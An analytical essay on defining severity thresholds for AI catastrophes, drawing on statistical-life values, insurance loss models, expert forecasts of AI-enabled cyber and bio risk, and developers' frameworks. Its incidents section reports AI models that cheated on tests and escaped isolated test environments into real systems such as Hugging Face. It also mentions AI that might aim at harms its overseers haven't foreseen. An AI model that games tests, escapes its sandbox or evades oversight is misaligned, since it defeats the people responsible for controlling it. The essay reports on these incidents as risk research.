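California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion both correspond to level 3, "moderate". However, each level has about five times as many deaths as the one below but ten times the cost, so the implied cost per death rises from about £1 million at the bottom of level 2 to £10 million at the bottom of level 5. This is probably a side effect of choosing round numbers, since a larger disaster doesn't obviously make each death worth ten times as much.

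### The value of a statistical life

Economists convert deaths to money more systematically, using the value of a statistical life. This is the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in their individual risks of death, enough to prevent one death on average among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,370 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the value is $13.7 million. Researchers estimate it mostly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs and from surveys.

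The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $13.7 million, in 2024 prices. Other American agencies have their own figures, and British values are much lower. HSE's guidance gave £1.65 million in 2008. It also mentioned a suggestion that companies whose risks are close to the intolerable limit should spend up to ten times the benefit of a safety measure, or about £16.5 million per death prevented.

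At the American figure of $13.7 million per death, 50 deaths are equivalent to $685 million and 1,000 deaths to $13.7 billion, while $1 billion is equivalent to 73 deaths and $200 billion to about 14,600. California's two thresholds, 50 deaths and $1 billion, are therefore fairly close to each other. OpenAI's older thresholds are much further apart, since 2,000 deaths convert to $27 billion and the framework's dollar threshold is in the hundreds of billions. Disaster records suggest the same mismatch.

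The conversion has several weaknesses for mass-casualty events:

- The value comes from choices about tiny risks. Someone who pays $1,370 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death can't pay $6.85 million to avoid a 1-in-2 chance. This matters little for a disaster that kills 1,000 people at random in a country of 340 million, because each person's risk is still tiny. It matters a great deal for a pandemic that could kill a tenth of the population.
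- The value covers what people would pay to protect themselves, and leaves out wider effects such as the collapse of a hospital system. Analysts can add some of these separately.
- Richer people can pay more for safety, so a value based on local incomes would count a death in Haiti for far less than one in Germany. Using one value everywhere avoids this, but it is then a moral choice and no longer a measurement.
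- People also care how a death happens. In a survey for HSE, *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, respondents gave about 1.5 times as much weight to a lung cancer death caused by asbestos as to a similar one caused by smoking. The only difference was whether business and government or the victim was to blame.

Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the number of deaths gives a meaningless result if everyone dies. At $13.7 million per person, the total is about $114 quadrillion, which is more than 200 times the wealth of all the world's households and still leaves out future generations. The value of a statistical life is a good check on whether two thresholds roughly match for events with dozens to thousands of deaths, but it can't determine how many deaths should count as a catastrophe.

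### How large is a global catastrophe?

In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković described a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They wrote that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not qualify, while one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would. They did not set an exact minimum between these figures, which differ by a factor of a thousand.

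Later definitions tend to set the minimum higher. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in a report also called *Global Catastrophic Risks*, required the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population (around 830 million people today), or a comparable impact. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, required the loss of a quarter of the population, or about 2 billion people, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply. That loss is about 200 times the 10 million deaths in Bostrom and Ćirković's upper example.

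Other definitions don't include a number. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 refers to events that could significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale. *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Schoch-Spana, Cicero and colleagues, 2017) describes biological disasters beyond the collective ability of governments and the private sector to control. This definition resembles Munich Re's top class of natural disaster, which exceeds a region's ability to help itself.

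Whether COVID-19 was a global catastrophe depends on the definition. Its economic cost of $13.8 trillion exceeds Bostrom and Ćirković's upper example. Its death toll is below 10 million by official counts but above it by estimates of excess deaths. It fell far short of the two population-based definitions. A high minimum is reasonable in those definitions because they help researchers decide what to study. As an AI severity threshold, however, the same minimum would exclude every disaster in recorded history except perhaps the Black Death.

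### Risk thresholds for AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from their AI models would be intolerable. The wording let them define these thresholds by what a model can do, and most have done so. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed adding explicit limits on likelihood and severity. For instance, a developer might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

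They describe two ways to use such a limit. A developer could estimate a model's risk and compare it directly with the limit, as other industries do. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Alternatively, the developer could use the limit to set its capability thresholds, by tracing the steps from a model's ability to the harm and finding the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

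To illustrate the second method, suppose a developer decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a biological attack with 1,000 or more deaths. Suppose also that experts estimate that five groups a year would attempt such an attack, that each has a 0.1% chance of making a weapon without AI, and that a finished weapon has a 10% chance of killing that many people. The capability threshold is then the point at which the model raises each group's chance of making a weapon by 0.0001/(5 × 0.1), or 0.02 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.12%.

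However, the developer couldn't measure such a small difference directly, because a trial would need more than 400,000 participants in each arm to detect it reliably. The threshold also depends on the estimate that there are five groups. If there were 50, the permitted increase would be ten times smaller. The exercise still provides a list of assumptions that outsiders can challenge one at a time.

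Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold in deaths or dollars applies equally to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas separate capability thresholds may allow much more risk from one than from the other. They add that setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. They also accept that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate, that limits involve difficult moral trade-offs, and that companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates.

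The history of nuclear power supports that last worry. Wellock recounts that around 1970 the reactor maker General Electric put the odds of an accident in which the emergency shutdown fails when needed at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the American regulator, accused the company of using "fake probabilities". Regulators had an informal goal of no more than a 1-in-a-million chance of a major accident, but checking whether any reactor met it would have taken generations of operating experience.

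Estimating accident probabilities can be useful even when the results are unreliable, because it involves working through the chains of failures that could cause an accident. The first full study of reactor accident probabilities, in 1975, had so many flaws that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected it four years later, but it had identified the safety weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

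Koessler and colleagues conclude that AI companies should define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but should rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Risk estimates would only inform that decision, though they could count for more as they improve. This seems right for now, given how widely even cyber insurers' models disagree. But it gives up much of the protection against motivated reasoning, since a company that treats its risk threshold as one consideration among many can still find reasons to exceed it.

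Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, are more willing to set thresholds early. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, they advise companies and governments to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds and to leave a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. They would compare the risk with a model to a base case without it, and treat a substantial increase as a warning even when nobody can estimate the total risk. Their eight risk categories range from biological weapons to discrimination and economic disruption, and many of these harms cannot be plotted on an F-N curve because they are not measured in deaths.

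A margin of safety helps only if someone knows roughly how wrong the estimate could be. A tenfold margin would cover the error in the number of groups in the example above, but not the gap between the estimates of General Electric and its critics. A limit ten times stricter may also keep useful models off the market.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes unsolved problems at each stage of risk management. It sorts them into problems where scientists disagree, problems where AI practice conflicts with established standards, and problems where the right method is known but companies don't follow it. In standard practice, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses the risks. Most organisations also don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, according to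 the paper. This affects any numerical limit, because an F-N curve adds up the frequencies of the listed accidents, and leaving some out makes a system look safer than it is.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to choose the limit, since the public bears the risk. At Canvey Island, analysts estimated the danger from existing plants, Parliament discussed it, and ministers decided whether it was tolerable. HSE later turned that decision into a general rule. AI regulators could start the same way, by publishing a risk estimate for one released model and asking elected officials whether they accept the risk.

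## What loss models exist for AI catastrophes?

No firm sells an AI counterpart to the hurricane models, which contain a catalogue of simulated events and a loss for each. Researchers have modelled a few kinds of attack using experts' estimates, while insurers have mostly just listed the perils.

### Adding imagined events to the record

The most general model comes from Carpenter and colleagues, who want to attach probabilities to scenarios like those in the US Treasury's terrorism exercise. They start from the compound Poisson process, a standard insurance model in which the total loss up to time *t* is

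*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, with *n* = *N*(*t*)

*N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes up to time *t*. Catastrophes occur independently at a constant average rate, and each loss *Z* is a random draw from the same distribution. The expected loss per year is the rate multiplied by the mean loss per catastrophe. The earlier four-event example is such a process, with 0.152 events a year and a mean loss of about $8.6 billion.

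There are almost no past losses from AI catastrophes with which to estimate either number. Carpenter and colleagues therefore divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. Relying only on observed events leads to what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing worse than the worst past event can happen. Florida's insurers made this mistake when they based their worst case on Hurricane Hugo. With AI, the worst possible loss may also keep growing as models become more capable.

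The proposed remedy is to deliberately imagine events that no one has imagined yet. In each round, an agency writes a detailed story about one such event, adds underwriters' figures for the event's frequency and cost to the estimate from past events, and publishes the total. Ideally, the story also shows a point at which someone could have prevented the loss.

Carpenter and colleagues compare the resulting estimate with that of an analyst who relies on past events and notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk. The analyst's estimate of the expected annual loss is too low by

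(1 − π) × rate of imagined events × their mean loss

Suppose past AI incidents cost an average of $0.1 billion a year. Underwriters judge that an imagined attack would happen 0.01 times a year and cost $40 billion, which adds $0.4 billion and raises the expected annual loss to $0.5 billion. An analyst who notices only a quarter of the imagined risk would estimate $0.2 billion and would also understate how much losses vary from year to year. Organised speculation helps most in the early rounds, before casual observers have caught up.

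This result follows almost directly from the definitions, because it measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not the truth. If the attack's true rate is 0.001 a year, the correct total is $0.14 billion, and the analyst who barely speculated is much closer to it. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, though they also consider underwriters so anxious that their estimates would lead a regulator to ban a technology needlessly. To address this, they propose keeping the storytellers and underwriters apart, so that the underwriters feel free to give a frightening story a very low probability. This separation may well help, but nobody has tested it on AI scenarios.

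The mathematics also requires losses with a finite mean and variance. A Pareto tail has a finite variance only if its exponent is above 2, and the exponents estimated from disaster records are lower. The result would therefore depend heavily on where the analyst capped the losses.

Another convenient assumption is that events occur independently. Carpenter and colleagues accept that one newly discovered software flaw could set off a series of attacks, and that damage to a power grid could spread to financial markets. They also warn that a misaligned AI system might prefer harms its overseers haven't thought of, a problem hurricane modellers don't have. Publishing the scenarios could then change the risk, so they suggest keeping some secret.

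Nobody can estimate the unimagined group. Each round removes one event from it, but nobody can know how many are left. The paper is also purely theoretical and includes no loss estimate for any AI catastrophe.

### Does crossing a threshold produce a heavy tail?

Developers who set capability thresholds assume that danger rises sharply at some level of ability. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tried to connect such a jump to the distribution of losses. The model has one randomly varying control parameter, which might be computing power or an AI system's autonomy. The loss is zero until this parameter passes a critical value, at which point the system jumps to a new state and the loss depends on how far that state is from the safe one.

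Perrier's theorem equates the chance of a loss greater than *y* with the chance that the parameter exceeds its critical value by at least a small margin. The margin shrinks to zero as *y* grows. If this held for real AI systems, a developer could control the risk of extreme losses without any loss data, by keeping the parameter well below the critical value.

The heavy tail, however, comes from Perrier's assumptions about the parameter or the jump. In the working example, the new state's distance from safety grows with the square root of how far the parameter is past its critical value. If the loss is proportional to that distance, a loss ten times as large requires the parameter to go a hundred times as far past the critical value. Very large losses are then extremely rare if the parameter follows a bell curve. If the parameter has a Pareto tail with exponent *a*, the loss has a Pareto tail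 with exponent 2*a*, which is lighter than the parameter's.

Perrier's alternative is to assume that the loss becomes infinite as the parameter approaches the critical value from above. This gives a Pareto tail even with a well-behaved parameter. But the worst losses would then come from systems that had only just passed the critical value, and more advanced systems would do less harm.

The theorem also has an internal problem. If the margin shrank to zero, the chance of exceeding *y* would stop falling as *y* grew, so every crossing would cause an unlimited loss. In the second half of the theorem, which derives the Pareto tail, the margin grows with *y* instead. Perrier calls the model a toy and uses no data. Perrier's model is a reason to look for sudden jumps in harm as AI systems improve, but not evidence that AI losses have a heavy tail.

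### From benchmark scores to cyber losses

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has gone furthest in producing numerical estimates. Its researchers use benchmarks, the standard tests that developers already run on their models, and ask experts what a given score would mean for real attacks.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study of one step in a criminal attack on a large American company, creating and installing malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. Experts then read five hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve them, depending on the puzzle. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the attackers' chance of success if that puzzle were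 the hardest their AI could solve.

The estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of the time and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Of the twenty people invited, seven answered every question. The researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the task. The experts had only 15 minutes for each puzzle, including discussion, and still disagreed widely at the end.

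*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach from the chance that a single step succeeds, which isn't a loss estimate, to whole attacks. The aim is to state the probability that a year's damage will exceed a given dollar amount, which would be a point on an exceedance curve.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) published the first full application in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

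In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million of damage, for a total of $100 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by half, the total would be just over $500 million. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 sets of estimates for just one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The experts gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between, a version of the Delphi method. For the other eight models, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

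The models compare three levels of AI: almost none (the baseline), the best available in October 2025, and a future system able to solve every task in two benchmarks. In seven of the nine models, the AI of October 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline. The future system raised it further. No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine models.

The ransomware model is the only one with both human and simulated estimates. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. Murray and colleagues conclude that the simulated results for the other models may be too low.

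In the remaining two models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI of October 2025 appeared to reduce expected damage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of that time would get in skilled attackers' way. But part of the decrease comes from how they expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues fit each quantity to a curve whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

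If the damage is most likely $5 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million, the expected damage is $20 million. If a simulated expert keeps the same most likely value but narrows the range to between $3 million and $7 million, the expected damage falls by three-quarters, to $5 million.

This curve has a fixed maximum, so no simulated attack can cause more damage than that, much as the Japanese earthquake models excluded an earthquake as large as Tohoku. Murray and colleagues recognise that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and that their method handles it badly. They asked experts about average damage, so the spread of the results reflects uncertainty about the average rather than how bad an unusually bad year could be. These models don't yet estimate the chance that damage exceeds a given amount, which is what anyone setting a severity threshold needs.

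The models also leave out improved defences and new kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The baseline for current AI has quickly become outdated. OpenAI now puts its Astra model at its Critical level for cybersecurity, so the estimates for the future system are probably more relevant.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (July 2026), the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, studies self-spreading malware that destroys data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. It considers what would happen if AI gave a quarter of moderately skilled attackers an ability that only elite attackers have now. In a small survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters, this assumption roughly tripled the median estimate of the chance that at least one attack would cost $10 billion or more in 2026. It also raised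 expected damage for the year two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

Because the survey used a $10 billion cut-off, its result is an exceedance estimate, but for only one point on the curve. GovAI ran the survey in 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. The capability respondents were asked to imagine is now much less hypothetical, so a new survey might produce quite different answers.

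### Estimates for epidemics

Two studies estimate how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) gave probabilities for 2028. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* builds up its estimate of the risk from a single attacker step by step.

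| | Forecasting Research Institute | GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker |
| Who made the estimates | 46 experts and 22 superforecasters | One author; six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work |
| Annual chance at baseline | 0.3% (median expert) | 0.15% |
| Annual chance with more capable AI | 1.5% (median expert) | 1.0% |
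| Assumed AI ability | Matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | Makes many more science graduates capable of such an attack |

The two studies agree fairly well, with increases by factors of five and nearly seven. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both depend on a small community of specialists who read the same literature. GovAI's reviewers gave medians similar to the author's, but all of them were very uncertain.

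The forecasters in the first study expected AI to match the virologists in about 2030, but testing showed that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By the median expert's reasoning, the annual risk therefore rose to 1.5% about five years earlier than expected. The forecasters thought that safeguards on AI models, combined with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would bring it back down to 0.4%. They misjudged AI's progress by about five years, so they could also be wrong about its consequences, in either direction.

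GovAI's increase of 0.85 percentage points in the annual probability of an epidemic corresponds to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Dividing the deaths by the added probability gives an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The dollar figure works out to about $8 million per death, well below the $13.7 million that the US Department of Transportation uses.

The Forecasting Research Institute's estimate covers only one threshold, 100,000 deaths, so the chance of a higher death toll depends on the assumed tail exponent. If the annual chance of exceeding 100,000 deaths is 1.5%, an exponent of 0.6, as in the historical record of epidemics, implies about a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of exceeding 10 million, while an exponent of 1.5 implies about 1 in 67,000. Asking the same experts about 1 million and 10 million deaths would have added far more information than asking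 more people about 100,000.

### Forecasts of any AI catastrophe

Forecasters can also estimate the chance of a large loss from AI without modelling how it would happen. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The median expert gave a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. If the risk were constant, these would be annual chances of about 4% and 5%.

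A second survey seems far more pessimistic. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in those five years would be 85%. That is higher than the first survey's estimate for a period almost five times as long, even though that survey's threshold was only 50 deaths. The risks surely overlap, so the true total could be much lower, but calculating it requires knowing how much they overlap. Splitting a question into many parts also tends to raise people's estimates, because each part reminds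 them of something that could go wrong.

Researchers also mean different things by "catastrophic". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example. It maps step-by-step paths to harm for six types of risk, including sudden and gradual loss of control over AI, but attaches no probabilities or losses. The numerical models above cover only cyberattacks and epidemics. Loss of control, which worries some developers most, has no comparable loss model. For gradual loss of control, it isn't clear what would count as an "event" or when it would begin.

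### AI in the insurers' models

Insurers worry most about a single point of failure, a shared technology whose failure would hit many customers at once. In 2025, analysts from the broker Guy Carpenter told a meeting of actuaries that AI was not yet one. They expected it to make ordinary cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*. Two modelling firms that often disagree, CyberCube and Cyence, shared this view. They thought too few companies depended on AI for enough of their revenue to make it a single point of failure.

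The distinction affects how a modeller would add AI to a catastrophe model. If AI helps attackers, the modeller raises the rates and losses of events already in the catalogue. If thousands of companies depend on the same AI model, its failure is a new event that causes losses at many of them at once. The two cases can be hard to tell apart. Matthew Berninger of Marsh McLennan, Guy Carpenter's parent company, pointed out that an attacker who goes from 10 attacks a week to 100 "could start to look like an aggregation".

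If AI helped cyber attackers, the effect would be hard to detect in current loss models. Suppose AI raised the annual chance of a $25 billion cyber loss by half, from 0.5% to 0.75%. The return period would fall from 200 years to 133, which would matter a great deal to an insurer. But the main cyber models' estimates of that chance already differ by at least a factor of four.

Even the direction of the effect is somewhat uncertain, because defenders use AI too. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, concluded in *A Mythos moment?* (2026) that costs may favour attackers. It expects the medium-term effect on systemic risk to depend on who has access to the best models, how much computing power they have and what they stand to gain.

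By 2026, CyberCube had become more concerned about AI as a shared dependency. In a threat briefing for the first half of the year, it urged catastrophe modellers to start including AI and warned that shared computing, cloud and model providers could become points of failure. On September 1, CyberCube (2026) released a framework that treats AI as a source of insurance losses well beyond cyberattacks. The company sells cyber risk models to insurers, so it has a commercial interest in persuading them that they need new models for AI.

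The framework, which Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *Machine State of Mind*, set out, has six families of events:

- legal claims over how developers build a model, such as copyright disputes
- wrong or harmful outputs that a person then acts on
- bad decisions that an AI system carries out itself
- decisions that cause physical harm
- attacks that use AI or exploit it
- failures of AI providers and their suppliers

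The document gives no rate or loss distribution for any of the six families, although its subtitle calls it a framework for "quantifying" AI risk. A hurricane modeller would be at roughly the same stage after listing the types of storm. Insurers can still use the document to check which of their policies would pay for losses from each family. Laux and colleagues expect the answers to differ between insurers.

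They also explain why exposure is hard to measure. An insurer can scan a company's systems from outside and find that it uses Claude, but not whether Claude drafts emails or approves payments. Questionnaires help, but the answers go out of date within months. Insurers had a similar gap in their exposure data before the 2011 Thai floods.

AI supply could fail without a technical fault, as one of their examples shows. In June 2026, three days after releasing its Fable 5 model, Anthropic withdrew it under pressure from the US government, and every customer lost access at the same time. Anthropic restored the model on July 1. Few businesses depend on a model that has been on sale for three days, so the episode reveals little about what losing an established one would cost.

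### Incidents as loss data

Most of the other incidents that Laux and colleagues list are lawsuits and frauds. The largest sum is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books it used to train Claude. A jury awarded $243 million over a fatal crash involving Tesla's driving software, and criminals used faked video of colleagues to steal about $25.6 million from the engineering firm Arup. These losses aren't draws from one distribution. The size of a copyright settlement, for example, depends on the law and the number of books, so it doesn't help estimate the cost of a cyberattack.

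The recent incidents closest to the developers' scenarios happened during safety testing. In July 2026, an OpenAI model trying to cheat on a test escaped from its isolated environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) says that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

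These are near misses, which safety engineers use to estimate how often accidents will happen. American nuclear regulators, for instance, calculate the chance that malfunctions at real reactors would have led to a damaged core. Multiplying the yearly number of near misses by the chance that each becomes an accident gives an estimated accident rate. If AI tests produced ten break-ins a year and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss, the rate of such losses from testing would be 1 in 1,000 a year.

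For AI, neither number is well known. Outsiders can't calculate a rate because they don't know how many tests the companies ran. Four break-ins would be alarming in a thousand tests but would suggest a rare error in ten million. The disclosures also came within about two months, after OpenAI's case had made headlines, so the cluster may partly reflect companies checking their old records. Several of the cases share a cause, the faulty connection to the internet, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent failures.

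The tests also differed from most customers' use because the models had instructions to attack something and either believed or had been told that the targets weren't real. A rate from such tests applies best to future tests of the same kind.

The break-ins provide almost no information about severity. Nobody knows what an AI model would have done with more time or a more dangerous target, so the chance that a break-in becomes a $1 billion loss has to come from a loss model or from experts. Estimating it can mean extrapolating far beyond recorded attacks. To count as catastrophic, a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to black out about 100 million people for a week, according to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a list of the organisation's reports. That is roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded grid cyberattack. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off around 230,000 people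 for up to six hours.

Insurance claims don't yet fill the gap. The cyber insurer Resilience reported that the most prominent AI attacks did not appear in its claims for the first half of 2026. Its report *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026) concludes that AI mainly makes old methods such as phishing more effective. However, claims from January to June could hardly have included the report's two main examples. A July report described one, a ransomware attack without a human operator, and OpenAI disclosed the other later. Resilience's claims also cover only its own customers' losses.

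A lack of large losses so far is also weak evidence of safety. If no AI incident has killed 50 people in the four years since ChatGPT's release, that would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.75 such events a year. With the 4% annual chance implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, there would be about an 85% chance of going four years without one.

### Could regulators check the modelled risk?

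SaferAI's researchers accept these gaps but argue that other industries also began with poor models. Their review, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that a system must meet however unlikely the accident. For example, a nuclear reactor has to survive a list of specified failures, and its operator also estimates the overall chance of core damage.

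AI developers can't easily guarantee that a model will never do certain things. Engineers design a reactor's cooling system part by part, but an AI model's behaviour emerges from training, and its developers can't derive its limits from first principles. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems with provable safety properties. Until those exist, a regulator would have to rely more on probabilities than nuclear regulators do, with much less data for estimating them.

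They suggest that regulators require developers to model how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. Independent experts would audit this work, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance before certifying the system for release. Capability tests, which most developers' frameworks use in place of a risk model, would instead supply inputs to one.

Auditors would need to check how a developer treated dependence between failures. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and the failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If the same trick defeats both, they fail together once in 100. A developer could therefore change its estimate by a factor of 100 without changing either safeguard's tested failure rate.

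The choice of experts could matter nearly as much. Suppose a regulator capped the expected ransomware damage a model could add at $100 million a year. SaferAI's human and simulated experts sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, so one group might put the addition at $30 million and the other at $300 million. The model would then pass or fail depending on which group the developer asked. The regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the experts itself and giving every developer the same baseline, much as Lloyd's gives every syndicate the same disaster scenarios.

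## What do these methods say about the AI thresholds now in use?

Two developers' risk estimates could not be compared if one counted disasters above $1 billion and the other only those above $200 billion, even if both used the same experts and the same baseline. OpenAI's own thresholds differ this much between its 2026 governance framework (50 deaths or $1 billion) and its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* (at least 2,000 deaths or $200 billion).

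### How much rarer the larger disaster is

Under the Pareto rule, a loss of at least $200 billion is rarer than a loss of at least $1 billion by a factor of 200 raised to the tail exponent. A heavier tail has a smaller exponent, which makes the difference in probability smaller.

| Tail exponent | A $200 billion loss is rarer by a factor of | If $1 billion losses come once in 10 years, $200 billion losses come once in |
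|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41 | 410 years |
| 1 | 200 | 2,000 years |
| 1.5 | 2,800 | 28,000 years |

Natural disasters and accidents, with an exponent between 1 and 1.5, fall between the last two rows.

The 40-fold difference between 50 and 2,000 deaths affects the probability less for epidemics than for terrorist attacks. With the exponent of 0.6 from the record of epidemics, events that kill at least 2,000 people are nine times rarer than those that kill at least 50. With the exponent of 1.4 from terrorist attacks, they are 175 times rarer. A developer that published only "the probability of severe harm" could shrink its figure by a factor of nine to several thousand by changing its definition of severe harm.

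### The implied price of a death

Dividing each rule's dollar threshold by its death threshold gives an implied dollar value per death. The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million per death in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates every year.

| Rule | Deaths | Dollars | Implied dollars per death | Deaths equivalent to the dollar threshold at $14.2 million each |
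|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million | 70 |
| xAI (August 2025), early SB 53 and first RAISE Act | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | 70 |
| OpenAI (2025), lowest reading | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million | 14,100 |

California's rate per death is 1.4 times the official value of $14.2 million, and xAI's is 0.7 times. Both are fairly close to the official value, even though nobody seems to have calculated them. OpenAI's rate is seven times the official value. OpenAI's vague wording allows other readings, but none brings the rate down to $14.2 million. Even 9,000 deaths and $200 billion imply $22 million per death, and 2,000 deaths and $900 billion imply $450 million.

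All these rules join the death and dollar thresholds with "or", so their drafters may not have meant to set an exchange rate between the two. They could reasonably have chosen the death threshold to mark a disaster that overwhelms hospitals and the dollar threshold to mark one that damages an economy, but nobody has published the reasons for either. An "or" rule also handles mixed disasters badly. An attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property does about $1.5 billion of harm at the official value per death but meets neither of California's thresholds, while an attack that kills 51 people and damages nothing qualifies with about $724 million of harm.

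SB 53 distorts the comparison further by counting a serious injury the same as a death. The US truck and bus regulator, FMCSA, grades injuries from 1 to 6 in its *Crash Costs Methodology 2025 Update* (2026), where level 3 is "serious". FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* values the suffering from a level 3 injury at 10.5% of a death, before medical bills and lost earnings. At that value, fifty such injuries come to about $75 million, a thirteenth of California's dollar threshold. xAI's rule and the fatality wording in OpenAI's 2026 framework avoid this problem by counting only deaths, but they would leave out the injuries from an attack that blinds a thousand people.

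Leaving out numbers causes a different problem, because reviewers have to choose their own threshold and may choose different ones. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models can't secretly work against their developers. The reviewers found no definition of "severe harm", so they based one on New York's law and a British government scale: more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Other reviewers could have started from OpenAI's older framework and judged the same argument against a disaster twenty times as deadly.

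### Beside past disasters and insurers' money

A natural disaster or accident somewhere in the world exceeds California's $1 billion threshold about once a week. That amount is about 0.6% of the $171 billion that Verisk expects insurers to pay for natural catastrophes in an average year, and about 0.1% of the $800 billion of capital that reinsurers held in mid-2026. The threshold would be far too low as a definition of global catastrophe. It is more reasonable in a law that mostly requires planning and reporting, since a company whose product killed 50 people would have caused one of the worst industrial accidents in recent American history.

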